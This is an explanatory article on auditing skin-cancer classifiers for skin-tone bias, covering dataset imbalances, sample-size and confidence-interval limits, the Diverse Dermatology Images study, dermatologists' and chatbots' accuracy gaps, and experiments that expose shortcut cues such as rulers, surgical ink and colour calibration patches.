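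These collections are of little use for auditing a cancer classifier. PASSION concentrates on eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo. Infections, inflammation and pigment disorders make up 85% of the images in DermaCon-IN. Dermatologists made the diagnoses in SCIN from photographs, which are weaker evidence than a biopsy of whether a lesion is malignant.

Newer skin cancer datasets record skin tone more often, but still include few patients with very dark skin. MILK10k contains 5,240 lesions, each with a clinical and a dermoscopic image, and biopsy confirmed nearly all the diagnoses. *PRISM* reports that the lesions come from Austria, Turkey, the US, North Macedonia and Australia. The dataset grades skin tone from 0 (darkest) to 5 (lightest), and *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* found only six cases in the darkest grade, too few to analyse separately.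 MIDAS, from Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic, records Fitzpatrick type. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* reports that it contains 3,830 images of 1,290 lesions from 796 patients.

### What a headcount hides

A dataset can have a sizable share of images showing dark skin and still be useless for testing cancer detection on dark skin. The hypothetical dataset below has 10,000 images, 10% of which show dark skin.

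| Diagnosis | Light skin | Dark skin | Dark share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashes and infections | 1,800 | 850 | 32% |
| Benign growths | 5,700 | 140 | 2.4% |
| Other skin cancers | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Melanomas | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| All images | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

A classifier that labeled every lesion on dark skin harmless would be right for 990 of the 1,000 images of dark skin, an accuracy of 99%, but its sensitivity would be zero. High measured sensitivity would also be weak evidence, because the images include only four melanomas. A classifier that found all four would have a measured sensitivity of 100% for melanoma, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 40%.

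Most audits report the number of images, which can exaggerate how many people a dataset covers. In the eight datasets for which Wen and colleagues could find the number of patients, 5,130 people supplied 48,419 images, more than nine each on average. A hundred images of dark skin might therefore show only a dozen people. The auditor should count patients and lesions as well as images, and should not split one patient's images between the training and test data.

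Sensitivity depends only on the malignant images, so the number of cancers in each skin tone group matters. Pope and colleagues set aside a third of the ISIC subset for validation, including 189 images of type III or IV skin. Only 27 of these were malignant, so a single missed cancer changes the measured sensitivity for this group by almost four percentage points. Cancers made up 14% of these images, compared with 25% of the whole subset.

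Melanoma is usually easier to tell from eczema than from an atypical mole. If the harmless images of dark skin mostly show rashes and those of light skin mostly show moles, specificity may look better on dark skin only because the task is easier. Fitzpatrick17k has many images of rashes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* counts 12,080 of its images as showing conditions that are not growths, 2,234 as showing benign growths and 2,263 as showing malignant ones. An auditor of a cancer classifier would do best to leave the rashes out, or at least to report them separately.

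Removing near-duplicates from Fitzpatrick17k leaves 11,394 of its 16,577 images. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) reports the effect on a subset of 3,230 images that dermatologists had described in detail. Light images fell by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, and dark images fell by 43%, from 424 to 242, so the original counts overstated the number of dark images relative to light ones. Duplicates can also inflate accuracy if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. This can happen across datasets too, since the 4,000-image SkinCAP dataset is largely a subset of Fitzpatrick17k.

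Photograph quality may differ between groups too. When Khalkhali and colleagues chose 2,000 ISIC images for manual skin tone labelling, they discarded 382 because obstructions such as hair hid the skin or too little skin was visible. They discarded more from the darker Monk shades, but they had sorted the images by average colour beforehand, so some of the discarded images may have been dark because of the obstructions rather than the patient's skin.

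These imbalances often occur together, which makes any gap in accuracy hard to explain. Pham and colleagues describe the same problem in dermoscopy research, where apparent differences between skin tones could come from pigment, the mix of lesions, body site, imaging method or patient selection. An auditor can reduce the problem by tabulating images by skin tone and diagnosis together, then by body site and source clinic. Many cells in the table will be empty, and the classifier remains untested for those groups of patients.

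### The objection from incidence

A low count of dark-skinned patients does not prove that anyone excluded them, because melanoma is rarer on dark skin. Khalkhali and colleagues cite a lifetime risk in the US of about 1 in 33 for white people, 1 in 200 for Hispanic people and 1 in 1,000 for Black people. A hospital that photographed every melanoma it treated would have very few images of melanoma on dark skin, even with excellent record-keeping and equal access to care. Incidence also affects the benign images, because melanoma clinics mostly monitor the moles of people at high risk.

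Alipour and colleagues list other causes besides incidence: unequal access to health care, poor photographs and camera software that works less well on dark skin. The datasets already depart from incidence by overrepresenting cancer. In the collections that Wen and colleagues reviewed, 13.6% of the images showed a skin cancer, a far higher share than among the marks on people's skin. The people who assembled these datasets sought out cancers because a classifier needs many examples, and they could seek out cancers on dark skin for the same reason.

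An auditor needs roughly 60 cancers to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, however rare the cancer is among patients with a given skin tone. At the lifetime risks above, 60 melanomas would arise among about 2,000 white people or 60,000 Black people. Waiting for ordinary clinic records to supply enough cases is impractical, so an auditor would have to search the pathology archives of many hospitals.

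The objection is strongest when it concerns the score itself, because a lower score for a mark on dark skin may be a correct estimate if the mark is less likely to be melanoma. But a classifier learns the odds in its training data. The invented dataset has one melanoma for about every 6 benign growths on light skin and one for every 35 on dark skin. If a classifier learned these odds exactly, a growth that scored 0.73 on light skin would score only 0.33 on dark skin with equally suspicious features, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first and clear the second. These odds would be wrong for a clinic that sees only lesions a doctor has already found worrying. Even where they were right, using the same threshold for everyone would miss more of the melanomas on dark skin, in patients whose cancers already tend to be found late.

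Differences in incidence also don't justify a shortage of acral melanoma images from Black patients, because acral melanoma is about as common in Black people as in white people. A dataset meant to cover both groups needs images of palms, soles and nails, where this type occurs. Gröger and colleagues searched their 1.1 million images for types of image that were largely missing, and the most prominent gap was nail disease.

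## Comparing accuracy between skin tones

An auditor with labelled images can run the classifier on them and compare its accuracy on light and dark skin. The result depends on how many cancers each group contains, which measure of accuracy the auditor picks, and how the groups differ apart from skin tone. All three factors affected the best-known comparison, which used the DDI images.

### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

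*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli et al., 2022) tested three classifiers on 656 photographs of biopsied lesions. The researchers began with Stanford patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino and had a biopsy since 2010. Two dermatologists determined each patient's Fitzpatrick type from clinic visit notes and photographs.

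For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the researchers looked for one on type I or II skin with the same pathological diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and their diagnoses had to fall in the same three-year period, because phone cameras improved over the decade. When no such match existed, the researchers accepted a similar diagnosis, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer, from someone who met most of the criteria. This produced 208 images of type I–II skin, 49 of them showing malignant lesions, and 207 of type V–VI skin, 48 of them showing malignant lesions. The 241 images of type III–IV skin, 74 of them showing cancers, are an unmatched convenience sample.

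ModelDerm is an online tool trained mostly on clinical images of white and Asian patients. Daneshjou and colleagues trained DeepDerm, following a well-known 2017 design, on clinical and dermoscopic images of mostly white patients. They trained the third classifier the same way, but only on the dermoscopic images in HAM10000. According to ConsultantLive's *Does Artificial Intelligence Worsen Health Care Disparities*, none of the three was in clinical use at the time.

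| Classifier | AUC on its own test data | AUC on all of DDI | Types I–II (95% interval) | Types V–VI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) |

All three classifiers did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm ranked lesions no better than chance. But the drop in performance from each classifier's own test data to DDI was larger than the gap between skin tones. DDI is a hard test because a doctor had found every lesion worrying enough to biopsy and some of the diseases are uncommon.

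Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, only the HAM10000 model's AUC gap of 0.15 is clearly larger than chance would produce. The other two models' gaps are in the same direction, but this is weak confirmation because all three classifiers were tested on the same images.

### From percentages to counts

For two of the classifiers, the gap in sensitivity was much larger. The table lists numbers of cancers, converted from the published percentages, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which work reasonably well for small groups.

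| Classifier | Cancers flagged, types I–II | Cancers flagged, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 20 of 49 (41%, interval 28–55%) | 6 of 48 (12%, interval 6–25%) |
| DeepDerm | 34 of 49 (69%, interval 55–80%) | 11 of 48 (23%, interval 13–37%) |
| HAM10000 model | 1 of 49 (2%, interval 0–11%) | 3 of 48 (6%, interval 2–17%) |

DeepDerm's sensitivity was 46 percentage points lower on dark skin (interval about 27 to 61 points), and ModelDerm's was 28 points lower (about 11 to 44). Neither gap is plausibly due to chance, but the size of each is very uncertain. Correct intervals would be slightly wider because some patients supplied more than one image.

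Fewer than 50 cancers per group were enough to reveal gaps this large. They would not be enough to show that a classifier has no gap. If *p* is the sensitivity in both groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cancers, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂)

If an audit includes 50 cancers in each group and measures a sensitivity of 80% in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. The auditor cannot rule out that the classifier misses about 16 more cancers in every 100 on dark skin than on light skin. The last column of the next table gives the chance that an audit would find a statistically significant difference if the true sensitivities were 80% and 70%.

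| Cancers in each group | Margin of error if both sensitivities are 80% | Chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±25 points | 11% |
| 50 | ±16 points | 21% |
| 100 | ±11 points | 38% |
| 200 | ±8 points | 64% |
| 500 | ±5 points | 96% |

An audit with 50 cancers per group would miss a 10-point gap about four times out of five, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such an audit is weak evidence that the classifier is equally accurate for both groups.

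Before claiming that sensitivity is equal, the auditor should set the largest acceptable gap and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. For a limit of 10 percentage points, this requires at least 123 cancers in each group, and 123 is enough only if the two measured sensitivities are identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the classifier is equally sensitive in both groups, the auditor needs about 340 cancers in each, seven times as many as DDI has on dark skin.

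Adding images of light skin, which are easy to find, does little to reduce the margin of error. With 500 cancers on light skin and 50 on dark skin, it falls only from 16 points to 12, and adding more light-skinned patients could not bring it below 11.

### Choices that change the answer

The HAM10000 model ranked lesions better on light skin (AUC 0.72) than on dark skin (AUC 0.57). An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would miss this difference, because the model called almost every lesion benign and flagged only 3 cancers on dark skin and 1 on light skin. The model's sensitivity on its own test data had been 68%.

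The reason is the decision threshold. Daneshjou and colleagues used the threshold that gave each classifier the best F1 score on its original test data. This is a fair test of how the classifier would behave in use, since a company would also fix a threshold before selling a product. But a threshold chosen on dermoscopic images may be far too high for clinical photographs, and the classifier's scores may also shift between skin tones.

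DeepDerm's false alarms indicate that its scores tended to be lower on dark skin. On light skin it flagged 69% of the cancers and 62% of the benign lesions. On dark skin it flagged 23% of the cancers and 32% of the benign lesions. Much of the sensitivity gap therefore arose because DeepDerm flagged fewer lesions of any kind on dark skin. A lower threshold for dark skin would have narrowed the gap without making the classifier any better at telling cancers from benign lesions. Its AUC on dark skin was 0.50, so a threshold that flagged 62% of the benign lesions would also have flagged roughly 62% of the cancers, only 7 points below the figure for light skin. Reporting sensitivity, specificity and AUC together makes this kind of failure visible.

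Comparing the share of images flagged as malignant can mislead more seriously, because cancer may be more common in the images of one skin tone than another. Pope and colleagues trained a classifier on ISIC images, and it flagged 27.5% of images of light skin and 15.9% of images of the type III–IV skin they call dark. They concluded that the classifier was biased because the ratio of the second share to the first was 0.58, and a common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8. But only 14% of the dark images in their validation set showed cancer, compared with more than 25% of the light images in the collection. A perfect classifier would have flagged only the cancers, giving a ratio below 0.57, so it would have failed the test too. Their classifier found 15 of the 27 cancers in the dark images, which is more informative about its safety than the ratio.

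The AUC also does not measure calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the lesions it scores at 0.2 are malignant. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested ADAE and the two runners-up from the 2020 ISIC competition. The models often overestimated the risk of cancer on new data. One of the two test sets recorded Fitzpatrick type and contained 603 images, 95 of them of melanoma. It had too few patients of types IV to VI for a comparison with dark skin, so the researchers could compare only types I and II.

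### What matching leaves uncontrolled

Two-thirds of the DDI cancers on dark skin were uncommon diseases, compared with one in seven on light skin. The uncommon cancers include Kaposi sarcoma, cancers that have spread to the skin from other organs, and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that can look like a rash. A classifier trained mainly on melanomas and carcinomas would perform poorly on these cancers on any skin tone.

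The researchers tried to match diagnoses exactly, but at least 25 of the 32 uncommon cancers on types V–VI had no counterpart with the same diagnosis, because there were only 7 uncommon cancers on types I–II. The common cancers may also differ between the two groups. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) note in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* that DDI has no basal cell carcinomas on types V–VI.

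Daneshjou and colleagues repeated the comparison without the uncommon diseases, both benign and malignant. ModelDerm's AUC gap disappeared, with 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. DeepDerm still scored 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark, and the HAM10000 model 0.75 and 0.62, but these differences could be due to chance because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained. The next table splits the cancers by how common the disease is and includes results from three dermatologists who judged the same photographs.

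| | Common, types I–II | Common, types V–VI | Uncommon, types I–II | Uncommon, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the group | 42 | 16 | 7 | 32 |
| Flagged by ModelDerm | 19 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Flagged by DeepDerm | 30 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Flagged by most of the dermatologists | 39 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

DeepDerm's gap clearly remains among common cancers, of which it flagged 71% on light skin and 31% on dark skin. ModelDerm's figures of 45% and 25% could differ by chance. If the cancers on dark skin had included the same proportion of uncommon diseases as those on light skin, and each classifier had kept its success rates for common and uncommon cancers, DeepDerm's overall gap would shrink from 46 percentage points to 40, and ModelDerm's from 28 to 18. The mix of diseases thus explains a modest part of DeepDerm's gap and perhaps a third of ModelDerm's, although 16 common cancers are a small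 sample for this calculation.

Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match for every difference. They note that further training on part of DDI closed the AUC gap. But that training also included examples of the uncommon cancers, so the result does not separate the effect of skin tone from that of the diseases.

The matching criteria did not include body site, lesion size or how advanced the cancer was, so differences in these could explain the gap in accuracy. Photograph quality is a less likely explanation, since the dermatologists rated it about the same in both groups. Pen marks and rulers can't explain DeepDerm's gap, because it did worse on images that contained them, and fewer of the images of dark skin had them.

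*DDI-CoCo* (2024) scored every DDI image for contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin, so an auditor can compare accuracy on light and dark skin at similar contrast. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, contrast would help explain it. The classifier would still be less accurate for patients with dark skin, however, because low contrast is part of what makes their lesions hard to classify. Adjusting for contrast is therefore the wrong way to decide whether a gap exists.

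If doctors' reasons for doing a biopsy vary with skin tone, one group's lesions may be harder to classify than the other's in a way that matching cases within the dataset cannot correct.

### Doctors' own gap

The three dermatologists in the DDI study had 5, 9 and 27 years of experience and saw only the photographs. By majority vote, they identified 41 of the 49 cancers on light skin (84%), but only 19 of the 48 on dark skin (40%). These figures come from the study's results table. The main text gives 72% and 59%, but the reported p-value of 0.000009 fits only the table's figures.

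The mix of diseases explains part of this gap. On common cancers, the dermatologists' sensitivity was still much higher on light skin (93%) than on dark (62%). But their AUC on common diseases was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.81, and they raised fewer false alarms on dark skin (21% of benign lesions, compared with 39% on light skin). They seem to have ranked these lesions about equally well but used a higher threshold for calling one malignant on dark skin. This could be because they know that skin cancer is rarer in dark-skinned patients, though the dermatologists were not asked about this.

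The result matters for classifiers because developers often use dermatologists' opinions of photographs as training labels. If more than half of the cancers on dark skin are labeled benign, a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would have the same gap in accuracy between skin tones. An audit that used the same kind of labels as its reference would not detect the gap.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment that tested doctors mostly on skin diseases that aren't cancer. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, along with trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The doctors viewed photographs from a set of 364 and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the images showed one of eight diseases that look inflammatory, including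 eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, the group of cancers that includes mycosis fungoides.

Dermatologists listed the right diagnosis among their choices for 38% of the images, and primary care physicians did for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on skin types V–VI than on types I–IV. The gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' first choice was right 20 points less often on dark skin for Lyme disease and 10 points less often for T-cell lymphoma. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin, which suggests that experience with it affects accuracy.

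Groh and colleagues also asked whether the doctors would send the patient for a biopsy. Dermatologists said yes less often for dark skin than for light skin when the condition was T-cell lymphoma, but more often when it was eczema or pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. Although the doctors were only judging photographs, their answers make it more plausible that doctors choose which lesions to biopsy differently on light and dark skin.

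After giving their diagnoses, the doctors saw a classifier's suggestion and could add it to their list, move it to the top or ignore it. On the eight main diseases, this classifier was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. Some doctors instead saw suggestions from a version in which many of the wrong answers had been replaced with right ones. This version was also about equally accurate on both skin tones.

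Suggestions from the ordinary classifier raised the share of correct first choices on the eight diseases from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care physicians. But they widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not widen by a statistically significant amount. In MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images*, Groh suggests that generalists know too little about how diseases look on different skin tones to judge whether they can rule one out.

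An auditor who tested that classifier alone would have found nothing wrong. To learn whether it helps patients equally, the auditor would have had to test it together with the doctors who would use it. The experiment is weaker evidence about skin cancer, because the doctors were naming rashes from a single photograph without a medical history.

### Results since 2022

Most later studies of general chatbots include very few cancers on dark skin. Housley and colleagues tested the older GPT-4o model on 324 DDI images of six kinds of lesion. Its first choice was melanoma for 100% of the melanomas on skin types I–II (5 of 5), 29% on types III–IV (2 of 7) and 43% on types V–VI (3 of 7). These counts were inferred from the confidence intervals.

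Housley and colleagues report a significant difference between the lightest and darkest groups (p = 0.038), but their test is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for them, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Their finding about false alarms is better supported. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a lesion was a melanoma 71% of the time on skin types I–II and 42% of the time on types V–VI. Only seven of the lesions on dark skin were melanomas, so most of its errors there must have been other lesions that it called melanoma. The study found no significant difference between skin tones when GPT-4o only had to say whether a lesion was benign or malignant.

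*Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* reports that GPT-4o identified 90.6% of melanomas in clinical images and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 79.6%. Of the 148 melanomas, 139 were on type II skin and 9 on type III, so the results don't show how well either model detects melanoma on dark skin.

Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. *DermFM* tested Google's Derm Foundation model by training small classifiers on the features it extracts from images. The AUCs were high, but sensitivity was noticeably lower on Fitzpatrick types IV–VI. One of the two datasets, PAD-UFES-20, has only one image of type VI skin, so this result, too, is mainly about type IV.

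Models that combine images with language have given mixed results. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of one such model, SkinGPT-4, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin. *Skin-R1* (2025) found no steady decline on a subset of Fitzpatrick17k:

| Fitzpatrick type | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
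|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Skin-R1 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 48.3% |

Accuracy is lowest for skin type II, one of the lightest groups. The accuracies cover skin disease in general, with diagnoses taken from an atlas, so the model could still miss more cancers on dark skin than on light skin.

*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their accuracy on the skin type each handles worst. On Fitzpatrick17k, SkinGPT-R1 did worst on type I, at 41.4%. Google's MedGemma 1.5 and Microsoft's LLaVA-Med both did worst on type VI, at 28.1% and 9.8%. On DDI, SkinGPT-R1's lowest accuracy was only 7.1%, and LLaVA-Med's was 1.4%. The paper describes this as a fivefold improvement, but 7.1% is still too low to be useful to the patients affected.

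A classifier with high overall accuracy still needs its results broken down by skin tone. PanDerm, another foundation model, reached an AUC of 0.91 for separating benign from malignant lesions, compared with 0.78 for the pooled judgement of human readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The Medical Republic's *New AI tool enhances skin disease detection and diagnosis accuracy* reported that PanDerm's developers were still planning standardised comparisons between demographic groups when they published the model in June 2025.

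Combining studies gives a smaller gap than DDI did. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found 18 studies of diagnostic accuracy, six of which reported results by skin tone. The pooled AUC was 0.89 on types I–III and 0.82 on types IV–VI. This is probably a better guide to the typical classifier than DeepDerm's results, but the dark group includes type IV, which may hide worse results on types V and VI. Tjiu and Lu also allowed skin type to be inferred from geography where a study did not record it, for example by treating patients in Taiwan as types III–IV. The AUC differed even more between settings, from 0.90 in specialist clinics to 0.81 for smartphone images, so an uneven mix of settings could account for some of the skin tone gap.

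Many studies of dark skin have no proper comparison group. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin* (Dowie, 2025) reviewed eight studies, most of which found lower accuracy on dark skin. One seemed to contradict this finding, with a model that correctly classified 86.5% of 163 images of skin types IV–VI. But the model was not tested on light skin, and only 11% of the images, about 18, showed a cancer. Another study reports 17% accuracy on type VI skin in Uganda, but compares this with 69.9% on light skin, a figure from the model's training results on different images. Neither study can show how much of its result is due to skin tone.

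The most encouraging result comes from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where some clinics use DERM, a classifier that helps decide which patients with suspicious lesions need to see a specialist. An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group in south-east England, found similar sensitivity across Fitzpatrick types, although the evaluators call this comparison exploratory. They measured the sensitivity of the whole pathway, in which clinicians reviewed the patients DERM would have discharged. The clinicians overruled DERM in 36% of those cases, and seven of the 754 patients they kept in the pathway turned out to have cancer. The pathway could therefore be equally sensitive across skin types even if DERM alone was not, provided that the clinicians caught the cancers it missed.

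## Testing for cues outside the lesion

A classifier's scores can depend on cues outside the lesion, and comparing its accuracy on light and dark skin does not reveal this dependence. *CAMEO* explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear beside cancers more often than beside harmless moles. Dermatologists also mark lesions for biopsy in blue or purple ink. A classifier trained on such images can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but has no medical bearing on it.

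Dark corners are a less obvious cue. A dermatoscope's lens and contact plate block light from reaching the edges of the sensor, leaving a dark ring whose shape varies between devices. The ring therefore helps identify the clinic that took the image, and if one clinic supplied more cancer images than another, it also helps predict cancer. Skin tone around the lesion can become a cue in the same way.

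Suppose 1,000 training images include 200 melanomas, and staff put a ruler beside 120 of the melanomas and 160 of the 800 benign lesions. Rulers are three times as common with melanomas (60%) as with benign lesions (20%). A classifier that learned this cue exactly would triple the odds of melanoma when it detected a ruler and halve them when it did not. A melanoma that would score 0.60 on appearance alone would score 0.82 with a ruler and 0.43 without one, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it in a clinic that doesn't use rulers. If staff used rulers less often for patients with dark skin, the classifier would miss more of their melanomas, even if the lesions looked the same.

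Auditors can look for shortcuts by hiding the lesion, comparing images of the same lesion with and without an artefact such as ink, or adding and removing artefacts across many images.

### Hiding the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the medical information from dermoscopic images in steps. They first blacked out the lesion, which left its outline visible. They then covered the outline with a black box, whose size still indicated the size of the lesion. Finally, they enlarged the smaller boxes to 250 × 250 pixels, which covered 70% of the 299 × 299 image. At each step they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on images altered in the same way.

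They used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The last column of the table comes from the same group's follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020). In that study, they also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images.

| What the network received | AUC, trained and tested on ISIC | AUC, trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | AUC on ISIC with an averaged background |
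|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

With the lesion and most of the image hidden, the network still reached an AUC of 0.71. On completely black images it scored 0.50, which is chance level. Bissoto and colleagues compared the 0.71 with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who had seen the lesions. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 ISIC images and 0.67 is a low benchmark. The experienced dermatologists in the meta-analysis cited by Pham and colleagues had a sensitivity and specificity that correspond to an AUC of about 0.83 or more.

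The network could also learn from the size and position of the masks, because very large lesions had larger boxes and each box was centred on its lesion. With the averaged background, the images differed in little else, yet the AUC was still 0.60. Part of the 0.71 therefore probably came from the boxes and not from rulers or ink. Lesion size matters medically, but the archive's images are not all taken at the same scale, so box size is not a reliable measure of it.

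### Why an available cue may go unused

Even with a perfect mask, an AUC of 0.71 in the erasure test would show only that the dataset contains a cue outside the lesion, not that an ordinary classifier relies on it. The network that produced this score was trained on images with the lesion erased, so it could only learn from what was left. A network trained on whole images can learn from the lesion and may make little use of its surroundings.

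The averaged backgrounds suggest that ordinary classifiers use the surroundings less than the 2019 result implied. Replacing the background lowered the AUC by 0.113 when the large box hid the lesion, but by only 0.048 when the lesion was visible. In their slides for the 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are "less biased than previously thought (but they are still biased)". This comparison is also indirect. They retrained the networks on the altered images, so it shows how well a network can do without the background rather than how much the original network used it.

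An auditor could cover the lesion with a black box and run the classifier without retraining it. But a large black box is unlike anything in most training data, so the scores might mean little.

The same distinction applies to methods that inspect a network's internal values. *ICON decomposition* (2026) planted two artificial artefacts, a microscope lens and a timestamp, in ISIC images at controlled rates and trained networks on them. The higher the rate, the more the network relied on the lens to predict melanoma. Probes, small models trained to detect a feature from the network's internal values, also flagged artefacts the network had never learned to use. The paper's method gave those artefacts almost no importance. The experiment used VGG-16, a 2014 design, so the method still needs testing on newer classifiers.

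### The same lesion with and without ink

An auditor can test whether a finished classifier responds to an artefact by changing only the artefact. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this with a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

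| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Nevi wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 of 107 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 of 107 |

The ink caused 41 more false alarms among 107 nevi, raising the rate from 159 to 542 per 1,000 benign lesions. The AUC fell by less than 0.05, barely reflecting this harm, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks lesions.

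After cropping, the marked images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked images had, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else near the edges may have been raising the scores, or the closer view of the lesion may have helped.

Because each lesion is compared with itself, differences in disease, body site or patient cannot explain the result. One possible explanation the researchers offer is that ink was more common with melanomas in the training images. In the ISIC images that Bissoto and colleagues annotated, ink was slightly more common with benign lesions. A classifier could therefore learn to associate ink with melanoma from one training set and with benign lesions from another.

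In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) used software to add scale bars to images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. They tested bars from six manufacturers on Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so at least one made the network flag every nevus. The other two had no significant effect on specificity. An auditor should therefore test the exact bars a clinic's equipment produces, since a result for one bar may not hold for another.

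This kind of test suits an audit for skin tone bias because auditors can measure false alarms on benign lesions alone, so the shortage of images of cancer on dark skin matters less. They should still run the test separately on light and dark skin, because violet ink contrasts less with brown skin than with pale skin and may therefore affect the score differently.

### Adding and removing patches in bulk

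Photographing lesions twice is slow, and it is impossible for lesions in an existing archive. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) edited the images instead. They studied coloured patches, which are oval colour calibration charts. The patches appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign ISIC images they collected (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The researchers trained a VGG-16 classifier on 80% of the images and kept the rest for testing.

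They removed patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with generated skin. They also pasted patches into images of malignant lesions and discarded the images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, leaving 361. Then they trained another classifier on images with all the patches removed and repeated the tests.

| Result | Trained on original images | Trained on cleaned images |
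|---|---|---|
| Benign verdicts that changed when a patch was removed | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Specificity before and after removal | 99.9%, 78.8% | 99.9%, 99.3% |
| Malignant lesions whose verdict changed when a patch was added | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Sensitivity before and after addition | 88.6%, 19.1% | 83.9%, 51.2% |

The fall in sensitivity shows that the 69.5% is a share of all the cancers tested, although the paper's text describes it as a share of the cancers that the classifier had found at first. With a patch present, the classifier missed about 78% of the cancers it had found at first.

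Editing an image can itself affect a classifier's output, so Nauta and colleagues also inpainted random areas in images without patches. Sensitivity fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. When they inpainted the areas where they had pasted patches, the large drops in score did not occur, so the patches had caused those drops, not the loss of the skin beneath them.

The patches also inflated the classifier's measured accuracy. Its specificity was 75.0% on the whole test set but 53.7% on images without patches. The shortcut explains only part of this difference, because specificity on the images with patches was still 78.8% after inpainting. Those images probably showed lesions that were easier to recognise as benign.

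Retraining on cleaned images almost eliminated the effect of removing a patch, with little change in overall accuracy. But adding a patch still changed the prediction for a third of the cancers, although the retrained classifier had been trained only on images without patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar object made its predictions unreliable. A changed prediction in an insertion test therefore shows that a classifier is sensitive to the object, but not that it learned the object as a shortcut, though a missed cancer is equally dangerous for the patient either way.

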